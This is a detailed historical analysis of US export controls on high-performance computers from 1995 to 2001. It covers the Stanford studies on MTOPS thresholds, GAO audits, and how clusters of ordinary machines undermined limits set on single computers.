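The builders reported flops and gave no MTOPS rating for any of these clusters. Flops cannot be converted to MTOPS at a fixed ratio, because the MTOPS formula also covers other kinds of arithmetic and gives less weight to additional processors. GAO's 2000 estimate of about 70,000 MTOPS was for clusters of readily available parts in general.

When Loki, Hyglac and Avalon were built, the export thresholds for Tier 3 countries were 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Because the rating rules excluded networks, Avalon's 140 nodes together had the same rating as a single node. The fastest mass-market processors were still rated below 4,000 MTOPS in August 2000, so a single-processor node of 1998 was very probably under the civilian threshold.

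In November 1997 only 12 countries had a computer faster than Avalon, and the fastest in Central or South America was little more than half as fast. Warren and colleagues expected the rapid growth of Linux in countries such as Mexico to change that. A similar cluster abroad would have been hard to notice. Avalon's builders made it public by submitting it to the TOP500, but a supplier's records would have shown only orders for 50, 20, 20 and 50 ordinary computers.

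## The Stanford studies of 1995 and 1998: should clusters set the limit?

In early 1995, before anyone had built Loki or Avalon, a US interagency group ordered a review of the computer export agreement between the United States and Japan. Goodman and colleagues at Stanford wrote *Building on the Basics* for this review in about three months. *Building on the Basics* concluded that the threshold, then 1,500 MTOPS, should be much higher, that nobody could control clusters, and that clusters should nevertheless not determine the level. GAO later called the study a key element in the decision to raise the limits in January 1996.

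### Three premises and two bounds

In the study's framework, a threshold makes sense only if three premises are true:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers, and lesser machines cannot solve them or can solve them only badly.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on these problems.
3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

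Controls have a purpose only if there are important applications and capable adversaries, and they work only if the computers can be controlled. The authors thought all three premises had held throughout the Cold War.

To find a workable threshold, the Stanford studies looked for a range of MTOPS ratings in which the premises still held. The lower bound of controllability is the performance of the most powerful computer that a country of concern can obtain regardless of the rules, either because it is a Western machine too common to track or because the country can build it. A threshold below this level burdens sellers without keeping any more computing power out of reach. The upper bound is the performance needed by the least demanding military application that requires more than the lower bound, because a higher threshold would release the computers needed to run that application.

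Both bounds move. The lower bound rises as faster machines reach the mass market, while the computing power needed for a given application gradually falls as programmers find better methods. Once the lower bound passes an application's requirement, export controls can no longer deny anyone the hardware for it. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended recalculating the bounds at least once a year. They also said the scheme could fail if the industry moved from powerful single machines to uncontrollable building blocks that buyers could combine, because the range between the bounds might then close and leave no room for a threshold.

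### What makes a computer hard to control

The study listed six properties that affect whether officials and manufacturers can keep track of a computer.

| Property | Effect on control |
|---|---|
| Size | A desktop or rack machine is easy to move and needs no special room, cooling or power supply. |
| Age | Owners replace computers after a few years, and the maker may lose track of the old ones. One maker said that customers removed half its machines within four years. |
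| Scalability | The owner can add processors after delivery, sometimes without the maker's help. |
| Units in the field | Companies put the number at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from about 200 to several thousand. |
| Dealers | If a maker sells through resellers, no single company follows a machine from the factory to the user. |
| Entry price | Many universities and company departments can buy a machine costing less than about $500,000 on their own authority, so the market is much larger. |

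Shared-memory servers scored badly on most of these counts. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand cabinets in its Challenge series, which held up to 36 processors. The Cray CS6400 held up to 64. The owner of a typical server could enlarge it by switching it off, inserting more processor boards and restarting it. Owners of the CS6400 could add processors while it was running, and existing programs generally needed no changes.

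Such upgrades already made a rating taken at shipment unreliable. In March 1994 a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum of 18. Under the MTOPS formula for shared memory, the full machine would rate about eight times as high as the small one. The manufacturers were confident they knew where nearly all their cabinets were, but they could not know how many processors each one now contained. Goodman and colleagues therefore treated the fully expanded machine as beyond control.

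They assumed that such a machine became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, when many were in use and a second-hand market had developed. On that basis the lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. The study's summary gives rounder figures of 4,000 to 5,000 in mid-1995, about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. The estimate for 1997 relied on machines already coming to market in 1995, so it needed little guesswork about future technology. But it was sensitive to the two-year assumption. Workstation makers often made 70 to 90% of a model's sales within two years, and the authors acknowledged that some models might become uncontrollable after only one.

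Computers built in Russia, China and India did not raise the lower bound. Engineers in all three countries had turned to parallel processing because they could not make fast enough processors at home. India's Param 8600 of 1992 combined 64 processing nodes, built from commercially available chips, for a peak of 1.5 gigaflops. By 1995, shared-memory servers sold in the West were faster than most, if not all, such machines.

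### Applications worth protecting

Goodman and colleagues reviewed about 700 computing applications at the US Department of Defense and interviewed the people behind some of them. They asked for the minimum computing power each job required, since the machine in use was often more powerful than necessary. Lockheed, for instance, had designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior computational scientists estimated that a minicomputer of 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough.

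This approach removed the two traditional reasons for the controls, nuclear weapons design and code-breaking. Simple nuclear weapons could be designed on a personal computer. More advanced designs required at least 1,500 MTOPS, and computers of that speed were already uncontrollable. Code-breaking could be divided so easily among ordinary machines that the authors believed cryptology could no longer justify a threshold at any level.

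The remaining applications fell into two groups, one starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and the other at about 10,000. Most of the more demanding ones involved sensors, weather or the direct support of military operations.

| Application | Computing power | Suitability for a cluster, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking anti-ship missiles by infrared | At least about 7,400 MTOPS | Divides well, but the computer must fit on a ship |
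| Modelling sound in shallow water | At least 8,000 to 9,600 MTOPS | Similar acoustic models unsuitable |
| Weather forecasts with 45 km resolution | More than 10,000 MTOPS | Poor results in tests |
| Modelling turbulent flow around submarines | 21,125 MTOPS | Not convertible to parallel systems at the time |
| Research on detecting submarines without sound | 2,000 to 4,600 MTOPS in use | Possible, but slower and less accurate |

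The study set out four possible ranges for the threshold. A level of 4,200 to 5,000 would control everything controllable but would be out of date within about a year. A level of up to 7,000 would last through 1996 and release the computers needed for very few additional applications. The study found little reason to choose a level between 7,000 and 10,000, which would release the computers needed for several kinds of sensor work. A level above 10,000 would also release those needed for military weather prediction and for processing images aboard unmanned aircraft.

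The government's limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Tier 3 was consistent with this advice, but its limit of 2,000 for military buyers was not, because the study had concluded that computers below 4,000 could not be controlled. GAO reported that officials could not explain or document how they chose 2,000. The advice to revise the limits every year had less effect. The study forecast that the lower bound would rise above the civilian limit in 1997, but the government kept that limit until August 1999.

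### The case for leaving clusters out

By 1995 some people were already arguing that the threshold should be at least as high as the performance of a cluster of ordinary workstations, because anyone could build one.

Goodman and colleagues accepted half of this argument. They wrote that a network of computers is "only as controllable as its most controllable component". If a cluster depended on a rare, proprietary switch, officials might control the cluster by controlling the switch. A cluster of ordinary workstations on Ethernet has no such part, so it is uncontrollable however fast the whole system is.

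They rejected the conclusion about the threshold because cluster networks usually had bandwidth and latency 10 to 100 times worse than the interconnects of integrated parallel computers. Clusters had given excellent results when each node worked on a separate job or when all nodes repeated one calculation on different data, but mixed results when the nodes had to share a single large calculation.

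Much of the evidence came from a draft paper by Timothy Mattson of Intel. Clusters had outperformed a single Cray C90 supercomputer processor, rated at 1,437 MTOPS, on ray tracing, molecular dynamics and seismic signal analysis. In most of Mattson's cases, adding workstations helped up to 8 or 12 nodes, but it rarely helped much beyond that. Clusters could not compete with integrated machines on weather prediction or on large sets of equations with few terms each, a very common problem in technical computing. Intel sold integrated parallel machines, so it had an interest in the comparison.

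A test of a weather program, published by Johnson and others in 1994, supports the same conclusion. They ran the program on up to 16 IBM workstations, each rated at roughly 40 MTOPS, connected by 10-megabit Ethernet. The cluster was only a quarter as fast as a single-processor Cray Y-MP rated at 500 MTOPS, and using more than eight workstations added little speed. The workstations' ratings added up to 640 MTOPS, but on this program the cluster performed like a Cray-type machine rated at about 125 MTOPS. The researchers' performance models indicated that even with links 100 times faster, the cluster would reach only half the Cray's speed.

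Goodman and colleagues concluded from such results that a shared-memory machine can generally run whatever a cluster with the same rating can run, but that many programs that run well on the shared-memory machine run badly on the cluster. So if officials cannot control a shared-memory machine of 5,000 MTOPS, they gain nothing by controlling a cluster with that rating, but they may still have good reason to control the shared-memory machine when they cannot control the cluster. Goodman and colleagues therefore based the lower bound on shared-memory servers, even though a cluster might be much faster on particular programs.

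They also had a practical reason, since no approved method existed for rating a cluster. In January 1995 a technical advisory committee had used a formula that assumed workstations in a cluster would run at 75% efficiency. The Stanford authors thought this figure far too optimistic except for the most coarse-grained programs.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Their reasoning holds for fine-grained programs. Suppose that in 1995 a buyer could link sixteen workstations of 500 MTOPS each, for a total of 8,000 MTOPS. If officials had raised the threshold to that level, they would also have released integrated machines with the same rating. A foreign navy could then have bought one to model sound in shallow water, a task for which the cluster would have been of little use. Setting the threshold without regard to the cluster would have kept the integrated machine under control.

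For coarse-grained programs the threshold had no such effect. A code-breaker could use the same sixteen workstations almost as well as one machine of 8,000 MTOPS, and could add more as money allowed. No threshold on single computers would have prevented this. The authors left clusters out of the lower bound, which kept the limit useful for some purposes, but it no longer measured the computing power available to an adversary.

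Goodman and colleagues recognised much of this problem. They proposed that the government list the applications it wanted to protect, then remove each one that people could run at comparable cost on uncontrollable equipment, including clusters. Only the remaining applications would justify the threshold. The decision to ignore clusters would then depend on how many important applications remained and how reliably anyone could show that clusters could not run them.

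The study does not make clear how many remained. According to one passage, more than two-thirds of the research and development applications could run on computers below the lower bound. According to another, about two-thirds could run, at some level of adequacy, on clusters or networks of such computers. Clusters should have raised the share if single machines were enough for two-thirds, but the study gives no separate figure for their contribution.

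The study's sorting of individual applications was also uncertain. In one chapter's detailed discussion, programs that prepare templates for recognising targets could be converted to run on very large clusters of workstations, but the chapter's summary lists them among the programs that could not readily be adapted to clusters. Research on detecting submarines without sound could move to a cluster, but a job that took one night would then take up to two weeks and lose accuracy. The study reports that this was unacceptable by American standards, though a laboratory abroad that could not buy the faster machine might well have accepted it.

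The argument from slow links depended on the networks of the time. In a simulation by Anderson and others, cited in one of the study's footnotes, 256 workstations outran both a 16-processor Cray C90 and a 256-processor Intel Paragon on a model of chemicals drifting over Los Angeles, but only with a high-bandwidth network, a parallel file system and much faster messaging software than PVM. The Stanford study also noted that the difference between a network of computers and an integrated parallel machine was blurring, and it called for a separate study of networked systems. In 2000 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached the opposite conclusion about whether clusters should set the limit.

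The authors' argument was stronger for computers that had to travel with military forces. Nearly all the operational applications they examined needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, often on an aircraft or a ship. The F-22 fighter was to carry a pair of computers rated at about 9,000 each. A faster network would not make a rack of workstations light enough for a fighter, reduce its power consumption or protect its cables from vibration. But these constraints did not apply to a design office or weather centre on land.

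### What changed in 1998

Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). The study kept the three premises and examined whether they still held, and in what performance range a threshold could satisfy them. According to its publication record at Georgia Tech, it provided much of the basis for the higher limits of 1999.

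Goodman, Wolcott and Homer found controls on hardware "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They easily found military uses for fast computers but struggled to find uses that met three conditions at once: the use had to be extremely important, a country of concern had to be likely to pursue it effectively, and lacking a controllable computer had to set that country back severely. In 1995 they had pointed to groups of applications above the lower bound, but three years later they had much more trouble naming applications that strongly justified the controls.

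The technical findings also weakened the chief argument made in 1995 against letting clusters set the threshold, which was that their interconnects were slow. When it announced the study, the Bureau of Export Administration listed better interconnects and the ability to network smaller systems to solve large problems among the main developments.

GAO reports that the new study discussed reviewing each computer at its highest attainable performance as a remedy for field upgrades. A PowerChallenge with two processors would then count as a machine with 18. This works for a cabinet because the number of slots is fixed, but it does not work for a cluster, which has no fixed size.

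The bureau also announced that the 1995 forecasts were correct, since computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS were widely available by 1997. This was an easy test, because the 1995 study had put the lower bound at twice that level or more from the start and had forecast about 7,500 MTOPS for 1997.

### Missing evidence

In September 1998 GAO criticised the evidence behind the first study. Goodman and colleagues had gathered market information from computer companies, which stood to gain from a higher threshold. GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis to support the claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study gave only vague limits for the properties that made a computer hard to track. It assumed that some machines would leak to countries of concern and argued that preventing this would cost too much, but did not estimate the cost.

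The criticism of the method is fair, although GAO's own report contains an example of leakage. After the 1996 revision, 17 American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. One case cannot show how often such sales happened, and the authorities did discover this one.

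GAO also found that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to Tier 3 countries from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Stanford estimate concerned American machines that nobody could keep track of, so this finding does not directly contradict it. GAO's comparison covered manufacturers of high-performance computers, not what a buyer could assemble from personal computers.

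More seriously, GAO concluded that the Stanford team had not assessed how well countries of concern could use these computers for military purposes, although the government had asked it to. The 1995 study gave a general indication of several countries' abilities in a table, but its detailed evidence came from American programmes. Goodman told GAO that the US government did not systematically collect the necessary data, and the study had recommended that it start.

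Personal contacts could not make up for this. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues had already examined how controllable computers were, from both the American and the Russian side. One Russian co-author headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons centre.

The executive branch raised the thresholds without its own analysis of the threat. A former Defense Department official told GAO that nobody had assigned the department to do one. Licences for computer exports fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, so officials reviewed far fewer sales in advance. In a companion report of September 1998, GAO found that, except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had still not identified how particular countries might use such computers or what performance they would need. Without that information, officials could not tell whether a buyer refused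 a large computer would have to abandon the work or could do it on a cluster.

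## The audit of 2000 and the repairs it listed

In 2000 Senator John Warner, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked GAO whether computer licensing still protected national security. The auditors worked from February to November and reported on 18 December. They concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective, because countries of concern could link uncontrolled computers into systems whose performance exceeded the control limits. Builders had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available parts, while the threshold for Tier 3 countries was 28,000.

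The auditors interviewed officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, the Central Intelligence Agency and the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. They also interviewed four manufacturers (Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Sun Microsystems) and the computer scientist responsible for the TOP500 list. They read technical studies and briefing slides, and observed meetings of the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a group of industry and government specialists that advised the Commerce Department. They described no tests on a cluster in their account of the audit's methods.

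The advisory committee reported in May 1999 that clusters had reached 70,000 MTOPS, and Livermore confirmed the figure in February 2000. The committee's industry members had a commercial interest in showing that controls did not work, but Livermore was a weapons laboratory and sold no computers. When the committee reported, the civilian threshold for Tier 3 was still 7,000 MTOPS, a tenth of that figure. A classified government study had already predicted in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously impair the controls by the turn of the century.

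### The president's reports to Congress

Whenever the president raised the threshold, the law required a report to Congress on the extent to which other countries could supply computers at the new level, every potential military use of such computers, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO judged the reports of February and August 2000 inadequate. Both described how foreign buyers could build fast clusters from affordable commercial products, but neither mentioned that clusters had already passed the new thresholds. Officials had left clusters out when they set the levels.

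The August report covered only 22 military applications. Its source, the 1998 Stanford study, listed 172 that ran on computers rated up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 on computers rated between 20,000 and 28,000. Defense Department officials told the auditors that they had lacked the resources to do their own review, so they reported on three of the study's ten categories. The study had cautioned that such figures were only rough indicators, since a program that ran on a machine of a given rating might also run on a slower one.

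The president's reports addressed the effect on national security with a general statement that most Tier 2 and Tier 3 countries had little experience with such applications. Officials based this statement, too, on the 1998 study, although the study stated that the government had provided too little information to judge which countries could use the computers productively.

### The Livermore analysis

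In February 2000 Livermore's analysts examined what would happen if the United States stopped controlling exports of computers rated between 2,000 and 40,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries. They thought it was inconsistent to control single machines at performance levels that clusters had already passed, and warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". GAO summarises their findings on hardware, system software, programming and daily operation.

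Commercial networking equipment had made it much easier to build an effective parallel computer than it had been three years earlier. Clusters achieved up to about a third of the performance of the best distributed-memory parallel computers of the day, and linking the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost. Avalon's switches and their connectors added about 15% to the price of the rest of the system.

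The system software that makes separate computers work as one was widely available. Most commercial parallel computers used the same software, so programming a cluster was no different from programming one of them. The programming was not easy, as Avalon's builders had found, but universities around the world taught the methods.

Running a cluster day to day was a greater drawback. Without the scheduling software that came with commercial machines, staff had to queue hundreds of separate jobs and move their data by hand. The analysts expected this to matter less in countries such as India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap. Los Alamos officials agreed that a cluster was harder to run than to build, and said people in both countries knew how to build one.

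### What the 70,000 figure measures

GAO does not explain how the committee or Livermore calculated 70,000 MTOPS. The regulations prohibited adding the ratings of networked computers, so there was no official method. In an appendix, GAO calls it inaccurate to multiply one machine's rating by the number of processors in the cluster. If the committee did this, the comparison with 28,000 depends on a method that GAO rejected.

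Ratings that manufacturers supplied to GAO in 1999 show that the method of counting could halve a cluster's figure. A computer with one 550 MHz Pentium III Xeon processor was rated at 1,283 MTOPS. One with eight such processors was rated at 8,983, an eighth less than simple multiplication would give, because the formula discounted additional processors even when they shared memory. By simple multiplication, 55 of the single-processor computers would reach 70,000 MTOPS. If the export formula had applied to networks, the same 55 computers on 100-megabit Ethernet, each counted as one element, would have rated about 35,000, which was still above the threshold. Reaching 70,000 would have taken about 150 of them.

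Livermore's estimate may imply a larger reduction, depending on what "a third as well" means. If the analysts compared the fastest clusters with the fastest integrated machines, the estimate is little help in rating a given cluster. If they compared a cluster with an integrated machine of the same nominal rating, a cluster with a summed rating of 70,000 MTOPS would do the work of an integrated machine rated at about 23,000. That is above the civilian threshold of 20,000 announced the same month, February 2000, but below the 28,000 announced in August.

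Avalon's results also vary with the program. The 140-processor version ran Linpack at 33% of its summed peak, based on the speeds TOP500 lists, and the galaxy simulation at only 12%. Integrated machines fall short of their peak too, so nobody can convert these percentages directly into an MTOPS rating. In March 2001 GAO criticised a Defense Department report for failing to consider that a cluster's performance depends on the application. The same criticism applies to a single figure of 70,000.

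The auditors' main conclusion does not depend on the exact number, because the rules set no limit on how many computers a buyer could link. A code-breaker loses almost nothing by using separate machines and could exceed 28,000 MTOPS with 22 of the Xeon computers. A buyer whose program ran at a third of the nominal speed could buy three times as many, if the program kept getting faster as machines were added. In the tests cited by the first Stanford study, many programs stopped getting faster at about twelve machines. Twelve Xeon computers together rate only about 15,400 MTOPS, so for such a program even a very large cluster would not replace an integrated machine at the threshold.

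Some specialists in government and industry told GAO that certain applications could not be adapted to clusters. Members of the advisory committee and a Defense Department official gave as examples problems that cannot be divided into parts and battlefield tasks that need rapid answers. The president's August report also acknowledged that a small number of applications still required traditional computers, but did not name them. The auditors accepted that thresholds on individual machines could still be effective for any such applications that were militarily significant. This was an important exception to their general verdict, but its size was unknown because nobody had listed the applications.

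### Twelve ideas for repair

The auditors collected twelve ideas for improving or replacing the system. They did not assess whether any was feasible, and they noted that most did not address clustering.

| Idea | What it would count or control | Effect of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Processor count | Processors in one computer | Defeats it, since each node can have a single processor |
| Power dissipation | Watts per MTOPS, relative to the size of the box | Defeats it, since each node has its own box |
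| Benchmark | Speed on a test program | Defeats it, since the cluster does not exist at the time of export |
| Sales | Whether a product has reached the mass market | Defeats it, since the nodes are mass-market products |
| TOP500 rank | Whether one computer is fast enough for the list | Defeats it, since a single node is too slow to qualify |
| Attainable performance | A computer's rating with every processor slot filled | Defeats it, since the owner can always add another computer |
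| Threshold at cluster level | Only single machines rated above the best clusters | Makes the rules consistent but leaves clusters free |
| Software | Programs with military uses | Does not defeat it, if the buyer has no substitute program |
| Interconnects | Switches, network cards and related equipment | Is the target, but suppliers were already worldwide |
| Memory bandwidth | Data rate between processor and main memory | Does not defeat it for programs that clusters cannot run |
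| Remote monitoring | The operation of an exported computer | Makes it impractical, since every node would need a monitor |
| Military countermeasures | No exports; US forces would adapt | Does not defeat it |

#### New ways to rate one machine

The advisory committee had examined three of the ideas and described the results in a paper of May 2000. One was to count processors, so that a computer with eight or more, for example, might need a licence for Tier 3. Manufacturers would no longer have to calculate MTOPS ratings, and officials would not have to raise the limit whenever processors became faster. Committee members objected that a processor count indicated performance no more accurately than MTOPS did. Specialists did not agree on what a processor was, and unusually powerful processors would need special rules.

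Japan used power dissipation to assess the environmental effects of computers. The committee rejected it as an export measure because two equally fast systems could get different results if they had different boxes, power supplies or disk drives.

The committee considered Linpack, the benchmark used to rank the TOP500. Its result depends on the operating system, and an exporter may not know which one the customer will use. The committee suggested further study because the test might become more relevant for computers of around 100,000 MTOPS. Some industry representatives told GAO that companies would never agree on a benchmark and that designers could get around any that officials chose. Unlike the MTOPS rating, Linpack can measure an entire Ethernet cluster, as Avalon's builders showed, but a company selling separate computers would have no cluster to run it on.

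#### Levels that follow the market

Sandia National Laboratory proposed linking the threshold to actual sales. Every six months, or when industry petitioned, the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to determine which American microprocessors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. The threshold would be a multiple of one such processor's performance. A company might also have to sell 100, 500 or more units of a new computer in the United States, and perhaps in Tier 1, before it could export the model freely to Tiers 2 and 3.

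The executive branch was already raising thresholds to keep pace with new processors, but, as GAO had told the Senate in May 2000, it relied on manufacturers' forecasts of what they would mass-produce next. Sandia's rule would have used sales figures instead, but experts doubted that these would be reliable, and a government official objected that the resulting threshold would have no basis in national security.

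Other experts suggested using the TOP500. A computer fast enough to enter the list at 500th place, or at a higher rank such as 250th or 100th, would need a licence. The list uses a public benchmark that anyone can run, and one or two new chips would not suddenly change the threshold. The list also includes clusters, so faster clusters would help raise the threshold and allow larger single machines to be exported without a licence. Avalon as a whole made the list, but none of its nodes would have needed a licence under this rule.

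#### Attainable performance and the level of clusters

Rating a computer as if all its processor slots were filled would have dealt with the four-slot machine shipped with one processor. Critics told GAO that a buyer could still install next-generation chips later, or link several computers without the government noticing. Some also doubted that officials could apply the rule consistently.

The government could instead have raised the threshold to the level of the best clusters, which supporters put at 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS, and revised it as processors and networks improved. Livermore's analysts said this would remove the inconsistency and acknowledge how exposed the United States already was, but that the national security agencies would need to review the consequences extensively. Critics asked how officials would choose the level.

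Unlike the general finding, this idea depends on the calculation behind the 70,000 figure. If a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS did only the work of an integrated machine rated at 23,000, a threshold of 70,000 would exempt integrated machines about three times as capable as the cluster that justified the change. For much the same reason, the Stanford authors had refused in 1995 to base the limit on clusters.

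#### Software

Several officials hoped to control the programs instead of the computers. The head of the Defense Department's High Performance Computing Modernization Program, which supplied computers and software to military researchers, described research on encryption that would stop military programs from running on unauthorised machines. A deputy under secretary suggested that a program might be designed to run on only one type of machine, or to destroy itself if someone tampered with it. Some commercial programs already required a key that the seller renewed every year.

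Most of the officials and company representatives whom GAO consulted were sceptical. They thought that security classification, export controls and commercial secrecy already protected the programs that could be controlled, and that it was impossible to control ordinary commercial software or Linux, which anyone could download.

The Defense Department nevertheless adopted the idea. Its report of 2 February 2001 concluded that buyers could easily circumvent MTOPS controls by late 1999 and recommended protecting national security software instead, according to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001). A 28-member commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, made a similar recommendation. CSIS's president, the former deputy defense secretary John Hamre, argued in Washington Technology's *Study* (2002) that nobody could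 develop an advanced fighter aircraft with commercial code.

Controls on military software would still work if countries built clusters, because a cluster is of little use for weapons design without suitable software. But they would not stop a country from writing its own. In March 2001, GAO pointed out that the government had not yet identified or developed the new controls.

#### Networks and memory

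Controls on switches and network cards would have addressed clustering directly. They could work only if the equipment came solely from the United States or from countries bound to enforce American export policy. Officials and manufacturers told GAO that companies around the world already made the equipment and that it was relatively cheap. Industry representatives thought that only some of the most advanced equipment could still be controlled, because it was proprietary and customers needed the maker's support. Avalon had used ordinary Fast Ethernet, so controls limited to that advanced equipment would not have affected it.

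The memory-bandwidth idea was meant for programs that could not be split. The Defense Department was considering a rule based on how fast data moved between a computer's processor and its main memory, possibly combined with the number of processors. It wanted to separate ordinary computers from traditional supercomputers, such as those made by Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, which had specialised processors. Industry experts estimated the world market for these machines at only about 300 a year, so officials could have tracked them much more easily than personal computers.

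This was the most promising of the hardware ideas, because it would have controlled machines that clusters could not replace. Adopting it would also have meant no longer trying to restrict the computing power available for coarse-grained programs. NEC and Fujitsu are Japanese companies, so the rule would have needed Japan's cooperation. The department was still reviewing the idea in 2000 and gave the auditors no further details.

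#### Remote monitoring and countermeasures

For remote monitoring, an exporter would fit the computer with a device that sent reports to a command centre in the United States. The buyer would have to cooperate, and could tamper with the device if it was left unsupervised. Officials said that even a working device could not show which application was running. Manufacturers were likely to resist, since legitimate customers might buy elsewhere to protect their privacy. The idea might suit a few large supercomputers, but hardly the ordinary personal computers used to build clusters.

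The last idea was for the Defense Department to prepare military responses to whatever other countries gained from faster computers. This would work whether those countries bought a supercomputer or built a cluster, but the department would need to know what they were using the machines for. Congress already required an annual assessment of the combined effect of licensed exports, including possible countermeasures, but it did not have to cover computers exported without a licence, which were the ones used in clusters.

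### What the departments did

GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts to assess the costs, benefits and feasibility of the options. It also recommended that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures were needed for unlicensed as well as licensed computers.

The Energy Department supported the panel. Commerce and Defense generally agreed with the findings about clusters and MTOPS but rejected both recommendations. Commerce called a panel unnecessary and counterproductive because the agencies were already examining the issue and CSIS was also studying it. It believed the best countermeasure was to ensure that the US military and defence industry kept their access to advanced computers. Defense replied that it was consulting experts about alternatives and continuously assessed the military capabilities of potential adversaries.

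When the auditors asked for details and documents, neither department provided evidence of a comprehensive study. The auditors also found that CSIS had a different task, to design an international agreement on militarily useful goods. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Export Controls on High Performance Computers*, issued in January 2001, does describe a review that began in autumn 1999, involved the security agencies and private experts, and considered large clusters.

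In the same month, Defense Secretary William Cohen wrote to members of Congress that the department had spent a year looking for a feasible alternative to MTOPS and had not found one. *What Experts Are Saying About Export Controls & National Security*, by the computer industry coalition CCRE, quotes the letter alongside extracts from the audit to argue for looser controls. The auditors had not drawn that conclusion. At a Senate hearing in March 2001, published as *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, Susan Westin of GAO said that they were not proposing to abandon controls or endorsing any particular threshold. She also confirmed that nobody, including GAO, had determined which of the suggested options were viable.

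When GAO asked Defense officials about the conclusions of their February 2001 report, they could not document them. They had dismissed some alternative measures as too costly and complex without estimating the cost. They may have been right that no hardware control would work, but they had not shown it.

A panel of government and industry experts met in 2004, under the advisory committee, and agreed on adjusted peak performance, the formula that replaced MTOPS two years later. GAO therefore lists its recommendation to Commerce as implemented. The new formula was simpler but still excluded networks. GAO recorded no action by the Defense Department on countermeasures, and none by Congress to require either study.

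## The 2001 rise to 85,000 MTOPS and the dispute over clusters as substitutes

On 10 January 2001, ten days before leaving office, the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the Tier 3 threshold from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS. It also merged Tier 2 into Tier 1, so companies could export computers of any rating to most of the world without an individual licence. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on Actions Concerning Digital Computer Exports* (2001), Clinton wrote that the Defense, Commerce, State and Energy Departments had recommended the changes.

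The officials who presented the new threshold saw little security purpose in it. In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), Deputy Defense Secretary Rudy DeLeon said, as Cohen had in his letter, that no form of hardware control would work. William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce, concluded that there was no longer a security reason to limit computer exports to any country except embargoed ones such as Iran and North Korea. The administration kept a threshold for Tier 3 because the 1997 law required one, and it asked Congress to repeal that requirement.

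### Clusters or faster processors

The White House fact sheet issued that day, *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001), gives two technical reasons for the failure of hardware controls. Single processors were becoming faster, and manufacturers could easily combine them in one machine. Better interconnects let users build large clusters, which the administration called "the single most important challenge" to controlling hardware.

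Officials also based the new threshold on what clusters could achieve. They had based earlier revisions on manufacturers' production forecasts, as Jeffrey Phillips of GAO later confirmed to the Senate. This time, Podesta said, the Defense Department had determined that "relatively unskilled individuals" could easily network uncontrolled computers to reach 85,000 MTOPS.

A reporter asked how many Pentium processors 85,000 MTOPS meant, and Reinsch answered 32 Pentium IIIs. GAO rated a personal computer with a 1.13 GHz Pentium III at 2,637 MTOPS, and 32 times that is 84,384, so Reinsch seems to have simply multiplied, a method GAO had called inaccurate for a cluster. If the export formula had applied to networks, the same 32 computers on 100-megabit Ethernet, each counted as one element, would have rated about 49,000 MTOPS. A buyer would have needed about 70 of them to reach 85,000, still a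 modest purchase for a laboratory.

Buyers could pass any threshold set for single machines by clustering them, and faster processors had greatly reduced the number of machines they needed. In 1999, GAO listed a single-processor Xeon computer at 1,283 MTOPS, so reaching 85,000 MTOPS by simple addition would have taken 67 machines. GAO put the new 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 at about 4,000 MTOPS, which reduced the number to 22.

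Podesta spoke as if people could already build such clusters easily, but Stephen Lord of GAO reported that the Defense Department had projected what Tier 3 countries could reach by the end of 2001. GAO had not examined the projection's assumptions in detail.

### The missing security assessment

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the change on 15 March 2001, five days before the last part of it took effect. All three witnesses came from GAO. Chairman Fred Thompson, a Tennessee Republican, complained that the government was "flying blind". He pointed out that the limit for military buyers in Tier 3 had risen from 2,000 to 85,000 MTOPS within about a year, and that nobody had independently assessed the consequences.

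GAO supported him on this. The president's January report to Congress covered the availability of computers abroad by acknowledging that other countries could obtain high performance through clustering. Like the reports of 2000, it did not adequately cover military uses or their effect on national security. It did not mention that computers rated up to 85,000 MTOPS could run all but four of the 194 military applications listed in the 1998 Stanford study. Three-dimensional modelling of submarines, for instance, could run at about 70,000 MTOPS. Defense officials had since given GAO information suggesting that the department now used 300 to 500 such applications.

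A list of military uses could not have made the threshold enforceable. But an assessment that excluded programs clusters could run, as the 1995 Stanford study had proposed, would have shown how much military capability the higher threshold released from control.

Defense officials could not document some conclusions, including that Tier 3 countries had the expertise to build clusters of any performance level. Susan Westin, who led the GAO witnesses, expected that Defense and Commerce officials would have defended the president's report as adequate if they had been present.

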